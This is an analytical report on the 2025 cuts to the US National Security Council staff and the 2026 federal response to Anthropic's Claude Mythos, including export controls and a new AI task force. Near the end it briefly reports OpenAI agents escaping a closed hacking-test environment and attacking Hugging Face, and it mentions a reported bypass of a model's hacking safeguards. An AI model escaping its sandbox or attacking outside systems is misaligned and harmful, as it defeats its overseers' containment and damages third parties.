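In April the White House began dismissing people Trump's own team had chosen. On 2 April the far-right activist Laura Loomer met Trump in the Oval Office and urged him to remove staff she considered disloyal. Lee, Madhani and Miller (2025), in *Trump fires NSC officials day after far-right activist Laura Loomer raises concerns*, report that the White House then fired at least three senior officials. One was David Feith, the senior director for technology and national security, a post Chhabra had held under Biden. Curlee, the acting senior director for intelligence programmes, lost her job on the day of the meeting. Trump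 played down Loomer's influence.

Waltz left on 1 May, after accidentally adding a journalist to a group chat about American strikes in Yemen. Trump had no obvious replacement and told his aides to find one. According to Axios' *How Rubio became Trump's minister of many hats* (2025), his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, suggested Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. Rubio became acting national security adviser and kept his existing post.

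The last large round of cuts came on Friday 23 May, three weeks after Waltz's removal, although Curlee's account does not separate the two events. Bowman and Ordoñez (2025), in *Trump shrinks National Security Council in major foreign policy shakeup*, report that staff learned at 4:30 p.m. that they had to leave by 5. The Middle East section shrank from ten people to five. The administration also moved the work of the council's legal adviser to the White House Counsel's Office, which Curlee considers more open to political pressure.

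### Rubio's two posts

Rubio is still the national security adviser. He held the role in an acting capacity until September 2026, when Trump made the appointment permanent, according to Curtis (2026) in *Sec. of State Marco Rubio Is Officially Trump's National Security Advisor*. After the Republicans' losses in the November midterms, Bloomberg reported that Rubio had discussed leaving the administration. IBTimes UK's *'I Literally Will Not Talk About 2028 Anymore'* reports that he denied it and said he had always planned to serve until the end of Trump's term.

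One objection to the arrangement is the workload. Thomas Wright, who served on Biden's staff, told Fortune that the adviser's post is "more than a full-time job" and that he had watched Sullivan work 14 or 15 hours a day. There is also a conflict of interest, because the adviser chairs the Principals Committee, where State argues its case against Defense or the Treasury, and Rubio now both chairs the committee and represents State. The Miami Herald reported that Michael Needham, one of Rubio's longtime aides, became a deputy national security adviser in May 2026. Geo News' *White House to replace National Security Council's Europe chief amid broader shake-up* (2026) cites sources who thought further staff changes that June could give Rubio tighter daily control of the council.

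But Rubio has the president's confidence, which Waltz had lost, and departments are more likely to follow an adviser who can speak for the president. It is harder to tell from outside whether he gives them a fair hearing.

### How many people left

The published numbers differ mainly because some reports count everyone at the council and others count only the people who work on policy. Alex Gray, who helped run the council in Trump's first term, makes this distinction in *Trump's drastic NSC cuts spark debate* (Phillips, 2025). He says the council grows to 300 or 400 people under Democratic presidents, whereas his team had about 110 "doing policy".

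Curlee counts 186 policy staff at the end of Biden's term, just under the legal cap of 200. The larger numbers come from Axios' *Scoop* (2025) and from Slattery and Holland (2025), in *White House National Security Council slashes staff in dramatic restructuring, sources say*. Neither source gives a breakdown, but the numbers presumably include support staff, whom the cap does not cover. The figure of 150 comes from a plan to cut the staff from about 350 people to fewer than 150, which Politico reported and Renmin University of China relayed.

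| Date | Number | Who is counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of Trump's first term | About 119 | Policy staff | Curlee |
| End of Biden's term | 186 | Policy staff | Curlee |
| Under Biden | More than 300 | Probably everyone | Slattery and Holland |
| May 2025, before the cuts | 350 | Probably everyone | Axios |
| May 2025, planned | Fewer than 150 | Probably everyone | Renmin University of China |
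| May 2025, expected | About 50 | Unclear, probably policy staff | Slattery and Holland |
| June 2025 | Fewer than 50 | Policy experts | Curlee |

So the council could have had almost 150 staff and fewer than 50 policy experts at the same time. Axios gives 350 as the current number of staff in May 2025, but Slattery and Holland write that the staff was already well under half its size under Biden before that month's cuts. Their account fits better with the departure of 160 people in January, and the 350 may be an old total. The policy staff probably fell by about three-quarters between January and June 2025.

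### Curlee's argument about coordination

Curlee argues that the council's main function is coordination, which no other part of the government can take over, although she writes that most people think of it as a place where advisers devise foreign policy. A department that works alone follows its own habits and interests. If the Treasury designs sanctions without asking the CIA, for example, it can ruin intelligence work that took years to build. The president may never learn that a better option existed, because the paper he receives looks complete.

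Coordination of this kind takes people who know how several departments work. Curlee gives the example of the official responsible for Iran, who must understand how the CIA prepares a covert action, how the Pentagon chooses targets and how the Treasury writes sanctions that will survive in court. No manual contains all this, and a loyal newcomer cannot learn it in a week. The White House dismissed people without a handover and so lost their knowledge. Departments could not find out whom to call, and some of Trump's own appointees waited weeks for access to secret programmes because the officers who could have arranged it were gone.

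She attributes several later failures to the cuts, especially in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The State Department did not urge Americans to leave the region until two days after the first strikes, when airspace there had already closed. This example supports her argument well, because diplomats and military planners need to prepare an evacuation together. Her other main example, Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz, is weaker, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff had warned Trump that it could happen and he went ahead anyway. A full set of meetings might have made the warning harder to ignore, but the council cannot overrule a president.

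Her own history of the council also suggests that a large staff is not enough. George W. Bush had about 204 policy staff, yet Donald Rumsfeld, his defence secretary, openly resisted the council's coordination, and nobody reconciled the departments' plans for Iraq after the invasion. Under Trump, Stephen Miller, one of the president's closest aides, runs the Homeland Security Council, a parallel body for threats at home. White House sources said it ran "like clockwork". Early in 2025 the NSC's senior directors for China, Russia and the Middle East tried to restart their meetings with the departments. Wiles suspended these meetings, and restarting them required Miller's personal approval. A convener therefore needs the president's support at least as much as a large staff.

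Curlee saw the events of January from inside the White House, but she was gone before the May cuts and the Iran war. She relies on other people's reporting for those later events, and she is criticising the administration that dismissed her.

### The case for a small council

Officials who planned the cuts told Axios that the council had too many layers of committees, which slowed decisions and produced jargon. One official said that such a system might suit a president whose cabinet members fight each other, but that Trump's cabinet members know and like one another. Anna Kelly, a White House spokeswoman, told The Daily Signal (*Inside Trump's Shake-Up of the National Security Council*) that a smaller council would improve coordination between the White House and the agencies.

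The officials gave Syria as an example. In May 2025 Trump announced that he wanted to end sanctions on the country, and the secretaries of State, Defense and the Treasury then told their deputies to make it happen. So did the attorney general, although her department had classified Syria's leader as a terrorist. An official called this "complete reverse workflow", because the decision came before the staff work.

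A senior White House official told Axios that the council's "bottom-to-the-top approach" does not work. This is a serious complaint, because if a paper has to satisfy every department on its way up, each one can remove the option it most dislikes, and the president is left to choose between compromises. Rubio, then a senator, made a similar point in 2017 when he told Trump that the Cuba policy Trump had promised was "never going to come from career staff". Michael Allen, a former senior director on the staff, told Phillips that Trump wants people to bring him decisions earlier than previous presidents did.

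Curlee says the committees produce options, while the officials say the committees remove them. Either can happen, depending on whether the committees send minority views up with the paper. The Trump administration's own rules let a single dissenting principal send a question to the president. This protects disagreements among cabinet secretaries, but not ideas that their assistants dropped two levels below.

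Robert Gates and Leon Panetta, both former defence secretaries, complained instead that the staff interfered in the departments' work. Under Obama, the policy staff reached 222, its largest ever. They objected that it held repetitive meetings and contacted combatant commanders, the officers who run American forces in each region, without going through the Pentagon. Congress responded by capping the staff at 200. Their complaint is a good reason to keep the staff out of operations, and perhaps to make it smaller, but Trump's first-term staff of about 119 already met that concern, so a cut to 50 needs a further argument.

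Robert O'Brien, the last national security adviser of Trump's first term, and Gray proposed a policy staff of 60, the number they say Dwight Eisenhower employed. They complained that holdovers from earlier administrations were trying to direct policy. Victoria Coates, who had been a deputy adviser to Trump, agreed that the staff should carry out his instructions rather than prepare options. But she warned that a very small staff could not make the much larger departments obey. In the first term, she said, it had taken "a fair amount of heft" to get them to designate Iran's Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation.

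The Syrian example is also an imperfect model for technology policy. Trump knew what he wanted, and the departments could act on it. In 2023, Biden's officials argued over how powerful a chip Nvidia could sell to China, a technical limit on which a president is unlikely to have a view. Someone has to work out such a limit before a president can give an order.

### How a staffed council made two technology rules

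*The Missing Convener*, an April 2026 article in Just Security, applies the argument about coordination to technology. It compares two rules from Biden's last year with several that the Trump administration still has to write.

The Justice Department's data security rule restricts the sale or transfer of large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data to China and other countries of concern. Biden ordered it in February 2024. In March the department published its plan with questions for the public, then held dozens of sessions with hundreds of participants. The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote the technical security requirements, and the intelligence agencies supplied classified assessments of the foreign threat. The NSC staff coordinated these contributions. The department issued a full proposal in October and the final rule in December.

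The Commerce Department's connected vehicle rule covers cars that communicate over networks, which a foreign supplier could use to collect data or interfere with driving. Commerce first considered restricting six kinds of vehicle system. After comments from carmakers, suppliers and foreign governments, it kept two, the systems that connect a car to networks and those that drive it automatically. It also limited the rule to passenger vehicles and exempted older software. Mondaq dates the final version to 14 January 2025. Just Security also credits the NSC staff with coordinating the departments on this rule. The Record's *White House officials meet with allies, industry on connected car risks* independently describes White House and State Department officials bringing together governments from Europe, Asia and elsewhere to discuss the risks.

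It is hard to say how much of this success is due to the council. Commerce narrowed its rule largely because of public comments, which it could have collected without the White House. The data rule is better evidence of the council's contribution, because the Justice Department could not have written the security requirements or the threat assessments alone. Even with coordination, Lawfare notes, the department missed an August 2024 deadline for its proposal, which was no surprise given the complexity of the subject.

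### The rules that lack a convener

Just Security expects trouble with four newer projects.

- **Known Investor Program:** The committee that screens foreign investments plans a list of approved investors from allied countries, who would get faster reviews. They must show "verifiable distance" from America's adversaries.
- **COINS Act:** By March 2027 the Treasury must extend its limits on American investment abroad to new technologies, including high-performance computing, and create a public database of the foreign companies affected.
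- **Agreements with foreign investors:** The administration wants to replace open-ended conditions on risky deals with concrete steps that a company can finish by a set date. Departments would have to agree on which deals to block outright.
- **Drones and cloud computing:** Commerce appears to be extending the powers it used for connected vehicles to both.

These rules could conflict if, for example, the investment committee puts a European fund on its list of approved investors and the fund then buys an American company that holds health records. The Treasury and the Justice Department could reasonably disagree about whether the earlier approval is enough or the Justice Department's data rule still applies to the purchase. Someone also has to decide what "verifiable distance" means for an investor that deals with a company on Commerce's Entity List. If nobody in the government settles these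 questions, investors and allied governments have to find the contradictions themselves.

Other arrangements can partly substitute for the council's staff. A White House office already reviews major regulations, but Just Security points out that it mainly studies costs and benefits, sees a rule late and has no routine access to the classified information behind it. Cleary Gottlieb notes that the COINS Act requires the Treasury to consult Commerce, State and other agencies. The Treasury can still ignore any objections Commerce raises.

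A larger council might not have solved the problem either. A report quoted in China Books Review's *For a National Economic Security Council* argues that the council naturally focuses on immediate crises, which limits its capacity to lead on economic security. Slow work such as aligning investment rules is easy to postpone during a war.

### Known and inferred effects on technology policy

The council lost the official responsible for coordinating technology policy when Feith was dismissed, and the administration later closed the directorate he had led. People with knowledge of the plans told reporters that authority would move from the council to the departments.

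Most claims about how the cuts affected particular policies are inferences. Just Security's warnings about the four projects are predictions, and the article does not show that any of the projects has yet produced contradictory rules. In chip policy, the administration repealed the diffusion rule and allowed sales of the H20 within months of the cuts. The timing alone does not show that the loss of staff contributed to these decisions, since Sacks had demanded the repeal and Trump agreed to the H20 sales himself.

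By late 2026 the administration was adding technical staff again, at least in cybersecurity. On 25 November the White House said its cyber teams were quickly hiring experts and would move under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council to ensure "effective integration" across the government's programmes. EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* reports that the National Cyber Director's office will join the new structure, but the White House gave no completion date. Trump had removed the director, Sean Cairncross, earlier that month. Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, filled in while Trump's nominee, Kirsten Davies, awaited Senate confirmation.

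The same announcement promised more than 400 recruits for CISA, on top of the 200 it had already added. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reports that members of Congress heard at a hearing six days earlier that the agency had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than when Trump took office. The White House had apparently concluded that cybersecurity needed both more specialists and a central body to coordinate them, which is close to what critics of the 2025 cuts had argued.

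## Washington's response to Claude Mythos in spring 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. After the previous year's cuts to the NSC staff, other officials organised the response, chiefly the Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff, the National Cyber Director and the commerce secretary. Within three months the administration had issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI, and had imposed and then withdrawn export controls on Anthropic's newest models.

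### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic's main claim was that Mythos Preview could, when a user told it to, find and exploit zero-days, which are software flaws still unknown to the software's maker and so unfixed, in every major operating system and web browser. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company's last public model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found about 500 zero-days in open-source software, and that the new one could find tens of thousands of vulnerabilities. Over 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired when Anthropic described them, so it withheld the details, and outsiders could check little of the claim. Anthropic gave the model only to selected companies and organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software first.

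Better evidence came from Britain, where the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up over previous frontier models". One of the institute's two kinds of test was the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. No model could complete any challenge at that level before April 2025.

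The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to complete control. The institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A security blogger's summary of the results, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), reports that it completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version, which the institute tested in May, finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the improvement could be partly luck. But the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10 attempts.

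These networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the results do not show that the model could take over a well-run bank. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports the further objection that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch caused no catastrophe. Officials still had reason to worry about places with weaker defences, such as rural hospitals and small utilities, which probably resemble the test networks more closely than a bank does.

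### April: the Treasury and the chief of staff

The Treasury had played no major part in AI policy before Mythos, but it is responsible for the security of the financial system. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, reports that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent convened the heads of the largest banks on the day of the announcement. Earlier in April, he and Vice-President JD Vance had questioned the chief executives of major AI and technology companies about the security of their models.

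Banks had warned Bessent that advanced models could expose the Federal Reserve systems banks use to send each other money, according to people familiar with the talks who spoke to Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*.

On 17 April Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. It had refused to drop contract terms that barred the military from using its models for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had designated the company a "supply-chain risk". A source familiar with the negotiations told Axios that both sides wanted to keep this dispute separate from Anthropic's dealings with the rest of the government (*Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*, 2026).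 The Treasury and other agencies were interested in using Mythos.

Someone had to settle how the government could work with a company it was also fighting. This is normally the national security adviser's job, but Wiles seems to have done part of it. She is close to the president but had not usually dealt with AI policy day to day.

### May: two disputes over the response

The White House put Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, in charge of responding to models like Mythos. His office coordinates cybersecurity policy from inside the White House, with a few dozen staff. In Politico's *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross is leading the effort* (2026), four current officials and five industry representatives, all unnamed, said they feared he lacked urgency and technical expertise. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, had also told Bessent he was worried about the speed of the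 government's response.

Bessent and Cairncross disagreed about who was responsible for what. Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect banks and critical infrastructure, according to anonymous officials and other people familiar with the dispute cited in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026). In June, unnamed sources told Axios that Cairncross believed the Treasury had become too involved (*Inside the White House's AI power center*). Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, said on the record that the president's team, including both men, was "working closely together".

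The reports agree, so the rivalry was probably real. They are much weaker evidence of who was at fault, since anonymous officials often speak for one side, and none of the reports identifies an attack or loss that a faster director would have prevented.

The other dispute was about policy. White House officials, again unnamed, described the positions to TechCentral.ie and The Daily Beast (*Rift emerges inside White House over AI regulation*). Hegseth and his deputy, Emil Michael, wanted tighter restrictions because they feared such models would end up in China. Bessent and Wiles wanted a voluntary arrangement with the companies. David Sacks, who had left his White House post and now co-chaired an advisory council, wanted the government to do less. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reports that in mid-May officials had to retract a suggestion by Kevin Hassett, the president's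 economic adviser, that the government might review AI models somewhat as it reviews medicines.

Departments also competed over who would test models. According to MEXC, the Washington Post quoted an insider who called the contest between Commerce and national security officials a "knife fight". The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that announcements about CAISI's testing disappeared from the website of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

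Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May, but the White House postponed it again. An unnamed official told The Daily Beast that Sacks had persuaded Trump to wait. In the usual process, the president would have received Sacks's objection and Hegseth's opposing one together, with the departments' responses to both.

### The executive order of 2 June

Trump signed the order 12 days later. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), deals mainly with hacking. It depends on the term "covered frontier model", which means a model whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that the government sets.

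The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a benchmark, a classified set of tests for measuring those capabilities, and to determine the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives the deadline as 1 August. The director of the NSA then decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to just below the threshold, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the tests are any good.

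By the same date the agencies had to design a voluntary framework for sharing models. A developer could ask the government whether a model still in development was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the two would choose together. The public might get the model later still. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing the partners, although early access could be very valuable to a company. The order also states that this section does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model.

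The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, in consultation with the cyber director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse's first job was to coordinate scanning, so that teams did not all search the same program and leave others unchecked. It then had to check whether reported flaws were real, decide which to repair first and help distribute the patches. This work could matter as much as the testing, because a model that finds thousands of flaws in a month can overwhelm the people who have to fix them.

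CISA was to issue binding instructions on defending civilian government systems, and to help hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order gives the council no task and mentions the national security adviser only once, as one of the officials to consult about CISA's instructions. Horizon, citing press reports, says the cyber director's office led much of the drafting and the council's cyber staff was not central to it.

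### NSPM-11 and the government's own AI

On 5 June Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum that replaced Biden's NSM-25. It covers the AI that the armed forces, intelligence agencies and other national security bodies use themselves. The memorandum requires agencies to adopt AI faster and buy the most advanced models from several suppliers. They should adapt commercial systems where they can and build their own where security requires it. They must test systems for reliability and keep the means to correct them. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for how people use AI, including whether they comply with surveillance law.

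The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or alter an AI system that a mission depends on. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, two former officials connect these terms with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argues that the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but leaves open whether the company, the president, the courts or Congress sets the limits on its use. Horowitz, formerly of the Defense Department, finds more continuity with NSM-25 than the White House admits. His main doubt is whether this administration will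 apply its own rules on accountability.

The memorandum set eleven tasks with deadlines.

| Deadline | Who leads | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September (90 days) | Defense | Update the directive on autonomous weapons |
| 3 September | Committee on National Security Systems and the budget office | Issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems |
| 3 September | Science adviser and the budget office | Plan secure computing facilities and a range for testing AI |
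| 3 September | Not specified | Issue a classified annex |
| 3 October (120 days) | Defense and the intelligence agencies | Speed up buying from several suppliers |
| 3 October | Defense, Energy, the intelligence director and the NSA | Help companies protect their models from theft and copying |
| 3 October | Defense, Energy, the intelligence director and the NSA | Start exchanges for sharing data and models |
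| 3 October | Office of Personnel Management | Begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts |
| 3 October | Defense and the intelligence director | Create a training curriculum |
| 3 October | Defense, the intelligence director and the NSA | Write a joint strategy for managing AI risks |
| 3 October | Defense, through the NSA, and the intelligence director | Submit standard methods for testing AI |

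Both deadlines have passed, but the agencies may not have met them. The memorandum does not require agencies to announce when they finish, and the annex is secret, so the public cannot check the whole list.

The national security adviser leads none of the eleven. Agency heads must report their exceptions to him and to the science adviser within 30 days of granting them. He is one of several officials to be consulted about the reserve of experts, and one of four who review the risk strategy before publication. The testing methods go to the science adviser and the cyber director instead. The national security adviser also will not receive the results of frontier model tests that he was due to receive under NSM-25.

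The Director of National Intelligence has a broader, more permanent task with no deadline. The intelligence agencies must prioritise collecting and analysing information about foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness. This covers chips, data, models, applications and foreign governments' AI policies. The State Department must then write a strategy for working with allies and sharing the findings with them. An analyst doing this work might discover that a Chinese laboratory was six months from matching Mythos. But although an American model caused the alarm, neither document requires anyone to forecast how quickly American models will improve.

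### Who does what

Horizon's guide, written in June, shows how widely the two documents and the events around them had spread the work.

| Body | Main AI security work in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Treasury | Leads the vulnerability clearinghouse; helps lead the benchmark and the voluntary framework |
| NSA | Decides which models are covered; helps companies secure their models |
| CISA | Instructs civilian agencies on cyber defence; helps lead the benchmark |
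| National Cyber Director | Advises on nearly every part of the order |
| Science office | Advises on the benchmark; helps lead the plan for computing facilities |
| CAISI, in Commerce | Tests models under voluntary agreements; its parent agency advises on the benchmark |
| BIS, in Commerce | Has no task in either document, but administers export controls |
| Energy | Develops AI for national security and helps plan computing facilities |
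| Director of National Intelligence | Leads the work on foreign AI |
| State | Writes the strategy for sharing findings with allies |
| National security adviser | Reviews the joint risk strategy; receives reports of exceptions |

This division only partly follows expertise. The NSA has some of the government's best technical staff on cybersecurity, and the Treasury knows the banks. But CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. CAISI already had agreements with the main AI companies, yet the order named only its parent agency, and only as a body to consult.

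According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, reports suggested that some officials wanted the traditional national security agencies to control this work. Days after the order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. OpenAI and others in the industry argued that a civilian agency should test models. An intelligence agency can compare a model with secret hacking tools, which CAISI cannot easily do. But an intelligence agency also has a reason to leave some flaws unrepaired so that it can use them. The Financial Times reported in June that the NSA was using Mythos to conduct cyberattacks.

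### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted organisations. Amazon researchers then reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Unnamed sources told Axios that Amazon took its concerns to Bessent, whose department does not oversee AI testing.

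On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter took effect at once and applied to both models and to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

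Anthropic argued that the government had overreacted. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says that weaker models could find the same flaws and that the method did not expose the most dangerous abilities. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both very strong. These claims come from a company defending its own product. The Center for AI Safety notes that Anthropic had judged the version with fewer safeguards too dangerous for the public, so officials had some reason to take any failure of Fable 5's safeguards seriously.

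The restrictions ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline, and the Pentagon and the NSA had not cleared it by 27 June, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). Three days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the remaining risk, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

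Anthropic had meanwhile improved its safeguards and promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious misuse quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a common industry standard. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce". OpenAI was also affected. The government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reports, and the company complained that such reviews were not sustainable.

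The legal basis was doubtful. Commerce relied partly on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the second rule applies to specific countries, such as China and Russia, whereas the letter covered foreigners from every country. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if the technology itself was not transferred, and people who send questions to Fable 5 do not receive the model's weights.

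Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's best defence of the controls, which is that access may let foreign laboratories copy some of a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. The essay finds this a weak basis for the controls because the export rules distinguish between being able to obtain a technology and actually receiving it. A software company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew the controls.

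### Speed and coordination without the council

The best argument for leaving the council out is that the departments acted quickly. Bessent met the bankers on the first day, when he reportedly still found the cyber director's office too slow. The executive order came eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement, whereas NSM-25 took a year. Commerce restricted Fable 5 three days after its release. With a small staff and an adviser who was also secretary of state, the council might have added another round of papers but no knowledge of banks or hacking.

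The comparison with Biden's council is somewhat unfair, though, because a letter to one company needs much less agreement than a memorandum for the whole government. The executive order did need agreement, and the administration lost time on it to disputes over who should be responsible and how strict to be. A national security adviser with the president's support could have brought both disputes to Trump in April or May, but could not have made him decide sooner.

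The strongest evidence that nobody reconciled the departments' aims dates from June and comes from a named official. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licences, but they did not have to approve this letter. Kessler said that Commerce had relied on its own evaluation of the risk, and that assessing models was CAISI's job. Ten days earlier, the executive order had given CAISI's parent agency only an advisory role in testing.

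Washington's aims conflicted. The order was meant to get powerful models to the people who defend hospitals, banks and power grids, but one department's letter led Anthropic to cut off defenders who were already using one. Allies also lost access. The letter made Anthropic switch off its best models for all its customers, a week after NSPM-11 required that no company be able to switch off AI on which a mission depended. The Pentagon called Anthropic a security risk while the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using the company's model.

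A short meeting on 12 June might have prevented some of this. Anthropic says it had been working for weeks with the cyber director's office, the science office, the Treasury, Commerce and national security agencies. Any of them could have asked whether the company could separate foreign users from American ones. A licence requirement with a few days' notice, or an exemption for infrastructure operators from the start, would probably have done less damage. Officials may also have known that the models would become unavailable and accepted it. If they believed that foreign spies could exploit Fable 5 within hours, waiting even a day was risky. But a small group of principals could have weighed that risk against the loss to defenders.

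The departments seem to have been good at noticing the danger but poor at choosing between their aims. More expertise in each department would not have made that choice easier, because the Treasury, the Pentagon and Commerce could each have been right about their own part of the problem.

Congress learned only afterwards how Commerce had made the decision. At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government increasingly made policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked how the government could make the next AI company come forward if sharing was voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers did not follow the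 order's path. The order had said it did not create a compulsory licence, but after the letter to Anthropic a company that declined to share its model had to expect one.

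## The Super Intelligence Force of October 2026

On 4 October 2026 Donald Trump announced a task force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI, and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. In the spring the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department had each dealt with AI in their own way. The Super Intelligence Force, as Trump called the new group, was supposed to bring the departments together, but he created it outside the National Security Council and gave it only 120 days.

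Researchers usually reserve the word "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, but Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to do the same in their letters, reports and websites. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) points out that the new term has no technical definition, so the task force deals with models already on sale as well as anything more advanced.

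### Break-ins by AI agents and the White House accord

AI agents are models that take actions on a computer, such as opening websites and running programs, with little or no human help. Developers test them in closed environments. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped one during a test of hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI and other companies then disclosed more cases. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, they often did so weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered the problem.

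On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. He did not want to respond with regulation, which he said would hold America back in competing with China. The accord covers the companies' internal controls and brings in outside auditors to assess the safety of their systems. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the executives also promised to meet regularly to set best practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

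Clayton may let the industry go further and set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He knows this model from his time as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in Trump's first term. In American finance, self-regulatory organisations write and enforce rules for stockbrokers, but the SEC supervises these organisations and can punish a broker itself if they don't. An AI organisation would have no such regulator unless the government created one or gave the job to an existing agency.

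### The four leaders and their 120 days

Trump named three leaders besides Clayton. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had argued in the spring for tighter restrictions on powerful models. Scott Kupor runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel department. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

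The first reports differed on who else belonged to the force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice-President JD Vance and Treasury secretary Scott Bessent. Other reports list only the four, and accounts of the first meeting mention no task for either man. Most likely, the four run the group and Vance and Bessent are at most ordinary members.

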